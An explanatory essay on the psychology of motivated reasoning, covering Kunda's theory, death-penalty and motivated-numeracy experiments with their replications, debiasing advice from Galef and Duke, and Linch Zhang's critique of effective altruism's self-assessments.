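# Motivated reasoning: the psychology, and the charge as made against effective altruism and in AI debates

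## Kunda's two kinds of goal, and the self-checks of Galef and Duke

Motivated reasoning is reasoning in which the wish for a particular conclusion shifts how a person seeks, recalls or judges evidence. The stock example is a smoker who finds a flaw in every study of smoking. *Known Unknowns in Motivated Reasoning*, a review of the research by Hutmacher, Reichardt and Altenmüller (2025), opens with a passage in which Francis Bacon made the same observation in 1620. Social psychologists later built a theory around it and ran experiments. Outside psychology, people now use the idea mostly as an accusation against political opponents, against effective altruists (members of a movement that tries to work out, with evidence and arithmetic, how to do the most good), and against each other in disputes over how dangerous AI is. How seriously to take such an accusation depends on what the experiments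 showed and on whether anyone, including the accused, can tell a wish from an honest prior belief.

### Two goals and a search through memory

Most later research starts from *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* (Kunda, 1990), by Ziva Kunda, then a psychologist at Princeton. Kunda was defending an idea that critics had badly weakened. During the 1970s they had argued that every experiment supposed to reveal wishful thinking could be explained without it. People who credit their successes to talent and blame their failures on bad luck might do so because they expected to succeed, and an unexpected failure looks like bad luck, rather than because they want to flatter themselves. Kunda thought the dispute had lasted because so few researchers asked how wishes influence reasoning.

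Kunda distinguishes between accuracy goals, where a person wants to reach the correct conclusion, whatever it is, and directional goals, where they want to reach a particular conclusion. Both can motivate reasoning, but most psychologists now use the term "motivated reasoning" only when a directional goal is driving it. A person can have both goals at once. In a 1976 experiment that Kunda describes, people watched a taped discussion among three strangers, one of whom they expected to date. They paid more attention to the prospective date and remembered more about that person, as someone would who wanted to know what their date was like. They also liked that person better. Kunda attributes the attention to the accuracy goal and the liking to the directional goal.

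In roughly the mechanism Kunda proposed, a student who wants to believe that she will do well at university starts by asking herself a question that already favors that answer, "Will I do well?" When she searches her memory, past successes come up more readily than past failures. She may then use what she finds to build a new belief, such as a theory that stubborn people like her do well in exams. Her wish can also affect which rules of inference she uses. Kunda cites an experiment on a hit-and-run puzzle, in which a witness says that the car was green and the reader also learns how common green cars are. Most people ignore how common they are, but people asked to answer as the green car company's lawyer used that information. Finally, the student looks over what she has assembled, and if it would persuade a dispassionate observer, she draws the conclusion. She feels objective throughout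 because she is unaware of the memories that didn't come up.

That last check is important, and people who use the term loosely tend to forget it. Kunda argues that people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits." They have to be able to construct a seeming justification, and sometimes they can't. For example, fans of a losing team kept their faith in it when an experimenter reminded them of a fluke that might have decided the game, but lost some of it when they had no fluke to blame.

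Kunda was unsure how much wanting a conclusion affects people's reasoning once it has led them to ask a particular question. People testing any idea, whether or not they want it to be true, tend to look for instances that fit it. Students whom an experimenter asked whether they were extraverted recalled more extraverted things about themselves than students asked whether they were introverted, though the experimenter had given neither group a reason to care about the answer. Motivation may therefore only determine which question people ask, and ordinary habits of thought may then lead them to the answer they want. Or motivated people may keep asking questions, such as whether a study's method is faulty and then whether the researcher is incompetent, until they find a reason to reject the evidence.

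### Wanting and expecting

All of this is hard to test because people usually want their existing beliefs to be true. If someone who weighs herself daily sees a reading ten kilos lower one morning, she will blame the scale, even if she wants to be thinner. Surprising evidence deserves extra suspicion, and that suspicion involves no motive.

The most famous study in the field has this problem. Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, surveyed 151 Stanford undergraduates and picked 48, half firmly for the death penalty and half firmly against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it doesn't. One study compared neighbouring states, the other compared states before and after they adopted the penalty, and the experimenters varied which method went with which result. The students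 then rated how well each study had been carried out, on a scale from −8 to 8. Supporters of the death penalty gave the study that found deterrence 1.5 and the other −1.6, while opponents gave them −2.1 and −0.3. After reading the same mixed evidence, supporters reported becoming more favourable to the death penalty (by 1.5 points) and opponents more hostile (by 1.7).

When the students had seen only a study's result, without any details or criticisms, both camps reported moving towards that result. They resisted once they had objections to work with. Kunda took this as support for her proposed limit on motivated reasoning, that people will refute unwelcome evidence if they can and otherwise believe it. She also admitted that the lopsided ratings might come from prior belief alone.

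Guess and Coppock (2020) ran the study again online, with 118 people in the original mixed condition, and found almost exactly the same lopsided ratings. But they disputed the finding that opinions hardened. The 1979 study had no control group and asked people to report their own change of mind, so Guess and Coppock also randomly assigned nearly 700 people to different pairs of reports: two in favour of deterrence, two against, one of each, and pairs that included inconclusive ones. Among both supporters and opponents, those who read two favourable reports ended up about one point higher, on a seven-point scale of belief in deterrence, than those who read two unfavourable ones. The evidence moved both camps in the same direction and by nearly the same amount. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, had earlier found that genuine polarisation after mixed evidence occurs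 but is infrequent. Apparently a person can call a study shoddy and still let it change their mind a little, which is a milder bias than the polarisation the 1979 paper is famous for.

Kunda's own caffeine experiment is better evidence of motive. She had men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little. That difference alone could again reflect prior belief, since heavy caffeine users may always have thought caffeine harmless. But men who consumed a lot of caffeine presumably thought so too, and they showed no such doubt. Neither did the women when the article described the health risk as minor. Heavy users doubted the article only when it implied a serious risk to themselves. This argument assumes that the male and female heavy users started with similar beliefs about caffeine,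 which is uncertain because Kunda didn't assign anyone to consume it.

In an experiment with William Klein, Kunda did assign the motive. Participants watched a man get a perfect score on a sample of history trivia questions. Some expected him to be their partner in a game and others their opponent, which had no bearing on how much history he knew. Future partners rated him higher. Future opponents said that luck played a bigger part in the game and that the average student was better at it, which would make his score less impressive. Even so, they rated him above average. The study is small, but it illustrates nearly all of the theory, including the limit on motivated reasoning, and prior belief can't easily explain the result.

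Thirty-five years later, the evidence supports some parts of Kunda's mechanism better than others. Hutmacher and colleagues report that people do remember information that fits their views better, but only slightly and not in every study. People also have reason to remember opposing points, for instance when preparing a rebuttal. The evidence is clearest for bias in how people judge information already in front of them. On whether that bias comes from what people want or what they expect, Hutmacher and colleagues describe a 2024 experiment by Celniker and Ditto, who measured separately whether people thought a policy worked and whether they supported it. Both affected how people graded a study of the policy.

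In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge argued that people have an immediate emotional reaction to a political name or idea, liking or disliking it before any deliberate thought, and that this reaction influences the thinking that follows. On their account, people have already taken a side before they begin the search for a justification that Kunda described.

### The bottom line

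Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose essays on rationality became the core of the web forum LessWrong, described much the same process from the reasoner's point of view. In "The Bottom Line" (2007), he imagines an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. A clever arguer offers his services to both owners, and the owner of box B pays more. The arguer writes at the bottom of a sheet of paper that box B therefore contains the diamond, then fills in reasons above, such as the blue stamp on box B. The stamp may well be evidence, but the arguer chose his conclusion before he gave any reasons, so a reader can learn from that conclusion only who paid more. Yudkowsky argues that people do this to themselves. Someone whose brakes squeal, and who doesn't want to pay for new ones, can find any number of reasons why the car is fine. His chance of a crash depends on how he first reached that conclusion,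 and the reasons he added afterwards don't change that chance.

This is Kunda's biased search, except that the hired arguer always succeeds in building a case, while Kunda's reasoner sometimes fails. That difference affects how much other people can learn from a motivated person's belief. Suppose, with invented numbers, that someone who badly wants a claim to be true manages to build a satisfying case for it 95 times in 100 when it is true and 70 times in 100 when it is false. If the claim started at even odds, hearing that she has built her case should raise its probability slightly, to 95/(95 + 70), or about 58%. For the hired arguer both figures are 100, so the probability stays at 50%.

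In another essay of the same year, Yudkowsky described motivated stopping, which means ending a search because the current answer is comfortable, and motivated continuation, which means prolonging it because the current answer is uncomfortable. He suggested that people should suspect motivated stopping when they have closed a question while quick, easy evidence is still available, and motivated continuation when they call for more evidence that they know will be slow and hard to get. The psychologist Arie Kruglanski had a similar idea in the 1980s, which he called "freezing", in which people with different goals follow the same line of thought but stop at different points. Kunda agreed that this happens, but thought that goals could also lead people to follow different lines of thought altogether, so if she is right, searching for longer is only a partial remedy.

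### Soldiers and scouts

Julia Galef, a writer and podcaster who co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, turned these ideas into advice in *The Scout Mindset* (2021). She uses "soldier mindset" for defending what one wants to believe and "scout mindset" for trying to see what is there, like a scout drawing a map. Everyone does some of both.

She borrows a way of telling them apart from the psychologist Thomas Gilovich. When people like a claim, they ask "can I believe it?" and accept it for one decent reason, but when they dislike a claim, they ask "must I believe it?" and reject it for one flaw. Experiments support this pattern, at least for beliefs people already hold. Edwards and Smith (1996), in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments*, found that people spent longer on arguments that clashed with their beliefs, tried harder to refute them, and then judged them weaker.

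Soldier mindset feels like being reasonable, so Galef offers thought experiments for catching it. People can ask themselves whether they would judge a rival's behaviour the way they are judging a friend's, whether they would still hold a view if the people around them dropped it, and whether they would choose their present situation if it weren't already theirs. In her outsider test, people ask what a newcomer would do in their place. Her example is from 1985, when Intel was losing money on memory chips. Andy Grove asked Gordon Moore what a new chief executive would do if the board threw them both out. Moore said the new chief executive would get out of memory chips, so they did it themselves.

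In her selective sceptic test, people ask themselves how credible a piece of evidence would look if it had supported the other side. For example, a man has fallen in love with an old house, and the surveyor warns of damp behind the kitchen wall. The man tells himself that surveyors always warn of damp, because nobody sues them for being too careful. He then imagines that the same surveyor had found the walls dry, and sees that he would have gladly accepted that finding. He doubts the surveyor only because he doesn't like the answer.

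The test reveals that he is applying a double standard, but not whether it is justified. If surveyors really do warn of damp too often, a warning is weaker evidence than a clean report, and he is right to treat the two differently. The experimenters had the same problem with prior beliefs. He can also ask whether he would tell a friend who was buying this house to ignore the report. If he would tell her to send for a damp specialist, he probably holds his theory about surveyors because he wants the house. He would then have no reason yet to think the wall is dry, though it may not be wet either, and a specialist costs little compared with a house.

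### A stake in being right

Annie Duke played poker professionally before she wrote *Thinking in Bets* (2018). Her advice starts with "resulting," her word for judging a decision by how it turned out, which is a costly mistake in poker. Her main example is the end of the 2015 Super Bowl. The Seattle Seahawks were a yard from winning when their coach, Pete Carroll, called a pass instead of a run, and the other team intercepted it. Commentators called the play choice one of the worst decisions in the game's history. Duke argues that it was defensible, because interceptions from that position had happened only about 2% of the time over the previous fifteen seasons.

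Resulting, or judging a decision by its outcome, doesn't require a motive, since neutral spectators do it too. It becomes motivated when people credit their own good results to skill and blame their bad ones on luck. That habit makes it very hard to learn from experience, because people who blame a loss on luck have little reason to look for their own mistakes.

Duke's remedy is to ask "wanna bet?" Suppose someone says, wrongly, that *Citizen Kane* won the Oscar for best picture, and a friend offers to bet on it. The offer makes the speaker wonder where they heard that, how good the source was, and what the friend might know. Duke wants people to put the same challenge to themselves, and to say how sure they are instead of just yes or no.

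There is decent reason to think a stake would help. To create an accuracy goal, psychologists make being wrong matter more without making either answer more attractive, and a fair bet does the same. Kunda reviewed several such experiments. People who expected to have to justify their judgments relied less on first impressions, and people with a reason to be accurate relied less on ethnic stereotypes when marking essays.

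The same review also gives most of the reasons to doubt that these checks work. In Philip Tetlock's experiments, telling people that they would have to justify themselves worked only if they heard it before they saw the information, and "wanna bet?" nearly always comes afterwards. Wanting to be right also doesn't help someone who doesn't know a better way to think about the problem. Kunda even suspected that a stake could make things worse for a person who already has a favourite answer, because they would put the extra effort into defending it. She knew of no experiment that had properly set the two goals against each other. Later experiments have, and Hutmacher and colleagues conclude that incentives and reminders to be accurate can reduce motivated reasoning to some degree (payment for correct answers comes up again with political beliefs). A bet also needs an answer that somebody can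 look up, so it works for the Oscars but not for whether it was wise to leave a job.

### Asking for the opposite

The best evidence for any of these checks comes from two experiments that Charles Lord, Mark Lepper and Elizabeth Preston published in 1984, before either book. The first returned to studies of the death penalty. Telling some participants to be as objective and unbiased as they could had no effect on the lopsided ratings. The bias disappeared when others were asked to consider what they would have thought of the same study had it found the opposite. The second experiment examined how people test their impressions of someone's personality, and considering the opposite again corrected more than an appeal to be fair.

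The instruction that worked is almost word for word Galef's selective sceptic test. The one that failed was only an appeal to an accuracy goal, which is a little awkward for Duke, although the follow-up questions she wants people to ask (how do I know this, what might the other person know?) go well beyond that. Kunda has a plausible explanation for the difference. People look for evidence that fits the question they are asking, and considering the opposite changes that question, while trying to be fair does not. In one experiment she cites, people who had to give reasons against their answers to general knowledge questions became less confident. People who had to give reasons for their answers did not, presumably because they had already thought of those reasons.

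Hirt and Markman (1995), in *Multiple Explanation*, reported three experiments in which explaining any plausible alternative outcome, not just the opposite one, reduced bias. This apparently worked because it started people thinking about several alternatives.

Nobody is sure why the technique works, and some of the possible explanations give reason for caution. *How Can Debiasing Research Aid Efforts to Reduce Discrimination?*, a review of such techniques, points out that people who have just considered both sides may simply split the difference, or feel less certain and move toward the middle of the scale. This looks like an improvement when people are too confident, but it would be a mistake for someone who was confident and right.

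The other is that related instructions sometimes have no effect. In the experiment behind *What happened and what proves you wrong?*, 293 participants judged a suspect who was innocent. The researchers encouraged some of them to try to falsify their beliefs, some to concentrate on the evidence instead of on a particular suspect, and some to do both. None of these instructions made their ratings of his guilt more accurate. The researchers suspected that the instructions were too brief to change an entrenched habit. Lilienfeld, Ammirati and Landfield reviewed techniques against confirmation bias in 2009 and treated it as an open question whether any would do much good among the general public.

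There seems to be no trial of whether people who read Galef's or Duke's book reason better afterwards. The 1984 result covers just one of Galef's tests, and under easy conditions. Lord, Lepper and Preston put the question to their participants at the right moment, about a study of the death penalty in which nobody had money or pride at stake. The man with the damp kitchen has to think of the question himself, even though he would rather not ask it.

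## Kahan's experiment on numeracy and politics, and its replications

If the man with the damp kitchen talks himself out of the survey, he has to live with the damp. Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, was interested in beliefs that have no practical consequences for the person who gets them wrong. Someone who underestimates the harm from climate change doesn't make his own weather worse, because one person's vote and petrol use have too little effect to matter. But if everyone he relies on thinks the danger is a hoax, he could lose friends and perhaps customers by taking it seriously. Kahan calls the result identity-protective cognition, which is motivated reasoning that keeps a person's beliefs in line with those of a group they depend on.

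On this account the bias makes sense for each individual, even though it is bad for a country that needs to agree on the facts. It should also be rare, since few facts become signs of group membership. Americans don't split by party over whether antibiotics treat bacterial infections, for example. When a fact does become such a sign, Kahan expected people who are good at handling evidence to be more divided than everyone else, because they have the same reasons to stay loyal and are better at finding support for their side. The cognitive scientists Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber had argued in 2011 that human reasoning evolved mainly for arguing with other people, which would also explain why people are so good at finding such support.

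### The skin cream and the gun ban

Kahan, Dawson and colleagues, in *Motivated Numeracy and Enlightened Self-Government*, tested this on 1,111 American adults in 2013. They first measured each person's numeracy, meaning skill with numbers and the habit of using it, on a nine-point scale. Then they showed each person the results of one invented study and asked what it had found. One version was about a new cream for skin rashes:

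| | Rash got better | Rash got worse | Share that got better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 | 75% |
| Did not use it | 107 | 21 | 84% |

Participants didn't see the last column. Without it, many people look only at the top row, see that far more cream users got better than got worse, and conclude that the cream works. Others compare 223 with 107 and overlook that more than twice as many people used the cream as didn't. The right comparison is between 223 out of 298 and 107 out of 128, which shows that people did better without the cream. The experimenters chose the numbers so that both shortcuts would give the wrong answer.

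A second version had the same numbers with the column headings swapped, so the data now showed that the cream worked. Two more versions replaced the cream with a ban on carrying concealed handguns, and the rashes with crime. In one, crime was more likely to fall in cities with the ban, which suits liberals. In the other, it was more likely to rise, which suits conservatives. Overall, 59% of people got the answer wrong, which is worse than chance.

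In the skin cream version, politics made no real difference and numeracy helped a lot, with 75% of the most numerate tenth answering correctly. In the gun ban version, only 57% of the most numerate tenth did, and answers split along party lines. Kahan and colleagues used a statistical model to compare people who scored seven on the numeracy test with people who scored three. Among the low scorers, partisans were 25 percentage points more likely to find the correct answer if it favoured their side than if it hurt their side. Among the high scorers, the gap was 45 points. This finding is known as motivated numeracy, the claim that people who are good with numbers use that skill selectively and so are more polarised on political facts.

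The gap widened because numeracy helped people mainly when the answer suited their politics. High-scoring conservative Republicans were 21 points more likely than low-scoring ones to read the table correctly when it showed that crime had gone up, but only 3 points more likely when it showed that crime had gone down. For liberal Democrats the advantage was 32 points when the answer suited them and 11 when it didn't, and the 11-point difference was well within the margin of error. Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people start by glancing at the table, like everyone else, then stop if they like the answer it suggests and do the division if they don't. This is much like what Yudkowsky calls motivated stopping.

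The experiment is ingenious, but its famous key estimate is imprecise. The difference between the two gaps was 20 points with a margin of error of 16, so the true figure could be as low as 4. In a result nobody had predicted, a person of average politics and average numeracy was 26 points more likely to get the gun problem right when the correct answer was that crime had gone up. Kahan and colleagues suggested that many people, whatever their politics, expected a gun ban to fail. If so, that expectation moved answers overall about as much as partisanship moved the answers of people with low numeracy.

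### Looking for the effect again

The first well-known attempt to replicate the finding was a small study by Ballarini and Sloman (2017), *Reasons and the “Motivated Numeracy Effect”*. They found a general political bias but reported that they had failed to replicate motivated numeracy. Kahan and Peters (2017), in *Rumors of the “Non-Replication” of the “Motivated Numeracy Effect” are Greatly Exaggerated*, objected that the study had far too little statistical power to support that claim, and presented a successful replication of their own. Their objection had merit. The psychologist Mark Brandt noted on the website of Kahan's research project that the sample was 66 students, of whom 1% were conservative (Brandt 2017). Ballarini and Sloman had given each student several tables, but this couldn't make up for having too few conservatives to compare with liberals. In an email that the statistician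 Andrew Gelman published in *Failure of failure to replicate*, Sloman conceded that they had tested only half of the hypothesis, though he stood by the report.

That objection doesn't work against the larger, later studies. *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (Persson and four co-authors, 2021) tested 3,000 people, using an analysis fixed in advance, and found no general tendency for the political gap to grow with numeracy.

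Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023), in *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning*, addressed the complaint about samples. They recruited 2,355 people from a panel built to represent the American population, after checking with one of the original authors that the panel was good enough. They kept Kahan's numbers and used five issues: gun control, health care, illegal immigration, police accountability and taxes. People gave 9.3 percentage points more correct answers when the result suited their politics. More numerate people did better overall, but the bias was the same size at every level of numeracy. The estimated interaction, which measures how far the bias changes as numeracy rises, was 0.002 (P = 0.94).

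On gun control, Kahan's own topic, the pattern leaned the other way. People in the lower half for numeracy did 19 points better when the answer suited them, compared with 2 points for people in the upper half, although that difference could be chance. Only taxation leaned towards the original result, and that difference wasn't statistically significant either. Stagnaro and colleagues also counted ten earlier attempts by other teams. One, in Australia, had reproduced motivated numeracy, six had failed to (including the one with 66 students), and three, including Persson's, had mixed results.

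There is good evidence that partisanship affects how people read a table, but little evidence that cleverness makes the effect worse. People prefer to quote the claim about cleverness, usually about clever people who disagree with them.

Part of the original pattern has recurred in later work. Kahan's most numerate participants did worse on guns than on skin cream, and *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases* (Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues, 2025) found the same kind of drop twice. British participants saw a table showing whether support for Islamic extremism rose or fell in German towns that relaxed their rules on Muslim prayer rooms. In the second experiment, highly numerate people got 85% right on the skin cream and 75% on the prayer rooms, while people with low numeracy did equally badly on both. The drop didn't depend on whether the correct answer suited the participant's ideology.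 Perhaps people who can work out the answer are less inclined to do so when they think they already know it.

Gustafsson and colleagues mainly wanted to remove the bias. In their first experiment, they showed people the problem again with a paragraph below it that worked through the arithmetic and gave the percentages. Overall accuracy rose, but the bias shrank only a little. In the second, they put the percentages in the table itself. Without them, participants who scored high on right-wing authoritarianism (roughly, a preference for tradition, obedience and harsh punishment) were right 64% of the time when the correct answer was that extremism had increased, but only 31% of the time when it had decreased. With the percentages in the table, the figures were 64% and 62%. Low scorers had the opposite bias, which also shrank, from 19 points to 13. Some of this could be practice, since everyone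 was seeing the problem for a second time and no group saw it twice without help. But practice alone would have helped in the first experiment as well.

This fits Kunda's view that people believe what they want only as far as they can justify it, because two percentages side by side make a wrong answer hard to justify. But perhaps most people avoided the arithmetic and guessed from what they already believed about religion and extremism, which would explain the result equally well.

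### Unequal judgements without a motive

The duller explanation deserves serious consideration, because people with different beliefs should judge the same evidence differently. Suppose one reader thinks a claim is 90% likely to be true and another thinks it is 10% likely. Each thinks a study has a 50% chance of being sound, then reads it and finds that it contradicts the claim. A sound study gets the right answer 90% of the time. An unsound one is right only half the time, so it has a 50% chance of contradicting the claim whether or not the claim is true.

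For the first reader, a sound study would contradict the claim 18% of the time. That is a 90% chance that the claim is true times a 10% chance that the study gets it wrong, plus a 10% chance that the claim is false times a 90% chance that the study gets it right. An unsound study would contradict the claim 50% of the time. By Bayes' rule, the probability that this study is sound is now 0.18/(0.18 + 0.50), or about 26%. For the second reader, a sound study would contradict the claim 82% of the time, and the same calculation gives about 62%. The two readers started with the same opinion of the study and neither preferred a particular conclusion, but the first now thinks the study is probably unsound and the second thinks it is probably sound.

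They should also revise their beliefs about the claim. Under the same assumptions, the first reader goes from 90% to about 79%, and the second from 10% to about 5%. Both move towards the study's conclusion even though they disagree about how good the study is, much as the two camps did in Guess and Coppock's rerun of the death penalty experiment. So lopsided ratings are poor evidence of motivated reasoning when nobody has measured what people believed beforehand.

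Gustafsson and colleagues argue that Kahan's task is different because it asks what the numbers in a table show, not whether gun bans work. They conclude that the biased answers are irrational whatever their cause. That is right about someone who works out the answer and then reports a different one. But a person who can't do the sum, or won't do it for £1.50, has to guess, and their existing beliefs are a reasonable basis for the guess. Gustafsson and colleagues accept that their experiments can't separate the two explanations, a point they credit to Baker and colleagues' 2020 paper *Interpreting politically-charged numerical information*. They add that people's prior beliefs probably came from motivated reasoning, for example through their choice of news. That may be true, but their experiments didn't test it.

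Two of the replications tried to separate the effect of what people want to be true from the effect of what they already expect to be true, and they reached different results. When Stagnaro and colleagues controlled for what people already believed about each policy, the effect of politics fell only from 9.3 points to 8.1, and prior belief had a separate effect of about 6 points. This is the best evidence of a motive in any of these studies, but it isn't conclusive. A short survey question measures a belief only roughly, and the part it misses can be mistaken for an effect of politics.

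Yu and Opfer (2024), in *Cognitive support for political partisans’ understanding of policy data*, gave the task to 1,000 Americans online and found no motivated numeracy when they sorted people by party. It did appear when they sorted people by their prior beliefs about the policy or the cream, and it appeared with the skin cream as well as the gun ban, although no political group has a position on skin cream. That looks much more like people relying on their expectations than protecting an identity. However, Yu and Opfer hadn't planned the analysis by prior belief, and their participants were unusual. More than half leaned towards thinking that a new rash cream would make rashes worse, and participants' politics only weakly predicted their views on gun control, which makes party a poor test of identity.

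Their planned comparison gave a clearer result. Showing the data as shaded lines of equal length, instead of in a table, raised accuracy from 43% to 56%. Accuracy improved as much on the skin cream problem as on the gun problem, so some of the apparent prejudice in these experiments is probably difficulty with fractions.

### Corrections that backfire

In the worked example, the first reader can dismiss the study, but she can't honestly come away more sure of the claim than before. If people did that regularly, it would be hard to explain by prior belief alone. Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported a case in 2010. They gave people a mock news story in which President Bush suggested that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction, and some versions added that inspectors had found none. Conservatives who read the correction became more likely to believe in the weapons. This became famous as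 the backfire effect, and many people concluded that correcting political falsehoods did more harm than good. Thomas Wood and Ethan Porter then tested for the effect with more than 10,000 people and 52 issues, and reported in 2019 that none of their corrections backfired. On the whole, people moved towards the facts, including facts that hurt their own side. Nyhan has since written that backfire effects are rare.

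### Paying for the right answer

Some people may not even believe the partisan answers they give. A Republican who tells a survey that unemployment rose under a Democratic president may only be expressing dislike of the president. John Bullock and three colleagues tested this in 2015 by offering small payments for correct answers to such factual questions, like Duke's bets but with no risk of losing money. The payments cut the gap between Democrats' and Republicans' answers by more than half. When the researchers also paid a smaller amount for "don't know", the gap fell by about 80%. Evidently many people had been giving their party's answer when they knew they didn't know the correct one.

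If a few cents can change people's answers, they probably weren't using those answers to protect anything that mattered much to them. Payment may either make people stop cheering for their side and report what they believed all along, in which case the original gap was never motivated reasoning, or make them want to be accurate, so they think harder and reach a different belief, in which case some of the gap was motivated reasoning. The first seems more likely for a question about past unemployment, where there is nothing new to work out.

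Later studies found smaller effects. Erik Peterson and Shanto Iyengar reported in 2021 that payment narrowed partisan gaps but left most of the difference in place. Steve Rathje and colleagues (2023) paid people to judge correctly whether news headlines were true, which reduced partisan bias by about 30%, mainly because people became more willing to accept true headlines that favoured the other side. The differences that remain when people are paid are presumably sincere. They still needn't come from motivated reasoning, because someone who has heard only one side's account of the economy will sincerely give answers based on it, even when paid to be accurate.

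### Whether one party is worse

A 2019 meta-analysis by Peter Ditto and colleagues pooled 51 experiments, with more than 18,000 participants, in which people judged the same kind of information more or less favourably depending on which side it helped. It found almost the same bias in liberals (a correlation of 0.235) as in conservatives (0.255). Jonathan Baron and John Jost replied that this was a false equivalence. They argued that many of the experiments couldn't separate bias from a reasonable use of prior beliefs, so equal scores needn't mean equal bias. They also pointed to other research in which conservatives did worse on measures of open-minded and reflective thinking. The first objection is a good one, but it applies equally to anyone who uses these experiments to show that conservatives are more biased. In 2022 Brian Guay and Christopher Johnston looked for a difference between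 the parties and reported "little evidence for the asymmetry hypothesis", as quoted in a recheck of their study by Briggs, Donnelly and colleagues.

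## Linch Zhang's 2021 critique of effective altruism

Effective altruists support causes including malaria nets, the welfare of farmed animals and longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority now. Choosing among them depends on estimates of how much good a donation or a career would do, and most of these estimates are much harder to check than a table about skin cream. For example, nobody can look up how much a careers charity changed someone's plans or how likely a nuclear war is.

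Linch Zhang (2021), in *The motivated reasoning critique of effective altruism*, argued that the people making these estimates probably lean towards the answers they want. Zhang was a researcher at Rethink Priorities, an effective altruist research organisation, and he usually distrusted both attacks on effective altruism and arguments that could apply to almost anyone. He called his own critique "half-baked at best." He began by saying that, in his experience, nearly every other group that sees itself as doing good, from public health bodies to climate campaigners, lets its mission get in the way of the truth. He saw no reason to expect effective altruists to be exempt.

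### Ten small favours

Zhang's best illustration is a story that a consultant told in a blog comment. In the 1990s the consultant worked for a startup with a new medical device. Its staff were honest, applied no pressure and didn't ask to see papers before publication, though they paid well and provided good dinners and trips to nice places. About a decade after the job ended, the consultant reread the cost-effectiveness analysis (an estimate of how much good a given sum or effort achieves) from it. The analysis leaned slightly in the device's favour at almost every step, from the study design to the choice of each number. Peer reviewers had missed this because each number was reasonable on its own, and the consultant had felt objective at the time.

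Small biases compound when an analyst multiplies inputs together. If an estimate is the product of ten inputs and each is 10% too favourable, the result is 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, times the correct value. If each input were instead equally likely to be too high or too low by that factor, most of the errors would cancel, and about two times in three the result would be no more than 21% too high or 17% too low. A reviewer can't tell the two analyses apart by asking only whether each input is plausible, because she also has to notice how many of the errors are in the same direction.

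### Believers and bystanders

Zhang's other worry is selection bias, the distortion that arises when the people or arguments one hears are not a fair sample. It can occur even when nobody reasons badly. A friend who worked in cryptocurrency trading had pointed out that most new companies in the business made sense only if bitcoin had a good chance of rising at least fivefold. Suppose a hundred sensible people each make an honest but rough guess at bitcoin's future. The average might be quite good, but the people with the highest guesses start the companies and do most of the talking, so anyone who listens to the industry hears mainly the highest guesses.

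Effective altruist organisations similarly tend to attract believers, since people who think a charity does little good seldom apply to work there. The movement's main source of careers advice is one of these organisations, and its staff conclude that working for such organisations does a lot of good. Zhang agreed with them, which he said made the issue hard for him to think about. Reading several analyses doesn't correct for this bias if believers wrote all of them, because their errors won't cancel out.

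Zhang listed three conditions that make motivated reasoning worse in a group, and thought effective altruism met all of them. Members have strong ideological reasons to prefer certain answers, they rarely find out whether they were right, and they have little contact with dissenting outsiders whom they respect. He admitted that the list was one-sided. He had spent ten or twenty minutes thinking about it, and it left out effective altruists' habit of arguing openly with one another.

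The lack of feedback is worst in longtermism. One reader of the post described a similar problem in their own life. After deciding that only consequences matter, this reader began eating more animal products, reasoning that abstaining used up willpower needed for more important work, and turned down requests for donations so as to keep the money for better causes. The reader never checked whether these trade-offs were real, and nearly all of them favored the convenient choice. The reader feared that longtermists were doing the same whenever they justified a project by its small chance of improving the future, since almost any project has such a chance. Another reader objected that longtermism doesn't allow this, because a longtermist still has to find the project that raises the chance most. That is correct, but the first reader was worried about people who stop before comparing projects,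 which Yudkowsky calls motivated stopping.

### Which way the errors lean

Zhang expected that if motivated reasoning was common in the movement, errors would tend to favour the conclusion an organisation wanted, and closer review would usually lower the organisation's estimated impact. Errors alone would not be evidence of motivated reasoning, since careless people make them in both directions.

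One case came from 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, which took credit in its 2018 review for some major changes in people's career plans. Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a large funder now called Coefficient Giving, asked some of these people more detailed questions about what they would have done otherwise, and some gave 80,000 Hours a much smaller role than the review had. But Cotra was following up some of the top cases, where overestimates are most likely even if the staff were unbiased, because overestimating a case helps to put it at the top.

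Giving What We Can, which asks people to pledge part of their income to charity, estimated its own impact in 2015. It discounted future donations by 3.5% a year, a rate taken from British government guidance, while other organisations in the movement were implicitly using rates of 10 to 20%. A $100 donation made in ten years counts as $71 today at 3.5%, but only $25 at 15%. The estimate also assumed that 5% of members would stop giving each year, which proved optimistic. It applied the average dropout rate to people who had needed persuading to give, though they probably drop out faster. This looks more like the consultant's story, since several defensible choices all raised the estimate. Still, an analyst in a hurry might take a discount rate from a government handbook without wanting a particular result.

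On animal welfare, Zhang relied on a 2018 critique of Animal Charity Evaluators, which recommends animal charities. Most of the errors listed in the critique made the charities look better. He also noted that the Good Food Institute, which promotes alternatives to meat, had paid a sympathetic consultancy to study whether companies could mass-produce meat grown from cells. The consultancy reached far more hopeful conclusions than an earlier study that Open Philanthropy had funded and that Zhang considered more careful. The difference fits motivated reasoning, but it fits selection bias equally well, since an advocacy group can hire people who were already hopeful.

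Giving Green, which recommends climate charities, became popular in the effective altruism movement soon after its launch. A critic then examined several of its recommendations and couldn't agree with any of them. Zhang, who hadn't checked the original sources himself, could forgive a new organisation its mistakes, but he was more suspicious of how readily people had accepted them. He thought effective altruists were pleased to have a climate charity to recommend that didn't sound weird. That may be true, but people also tend to trust a newcomer that uses their methods and vocabulary, whatever it recommends.

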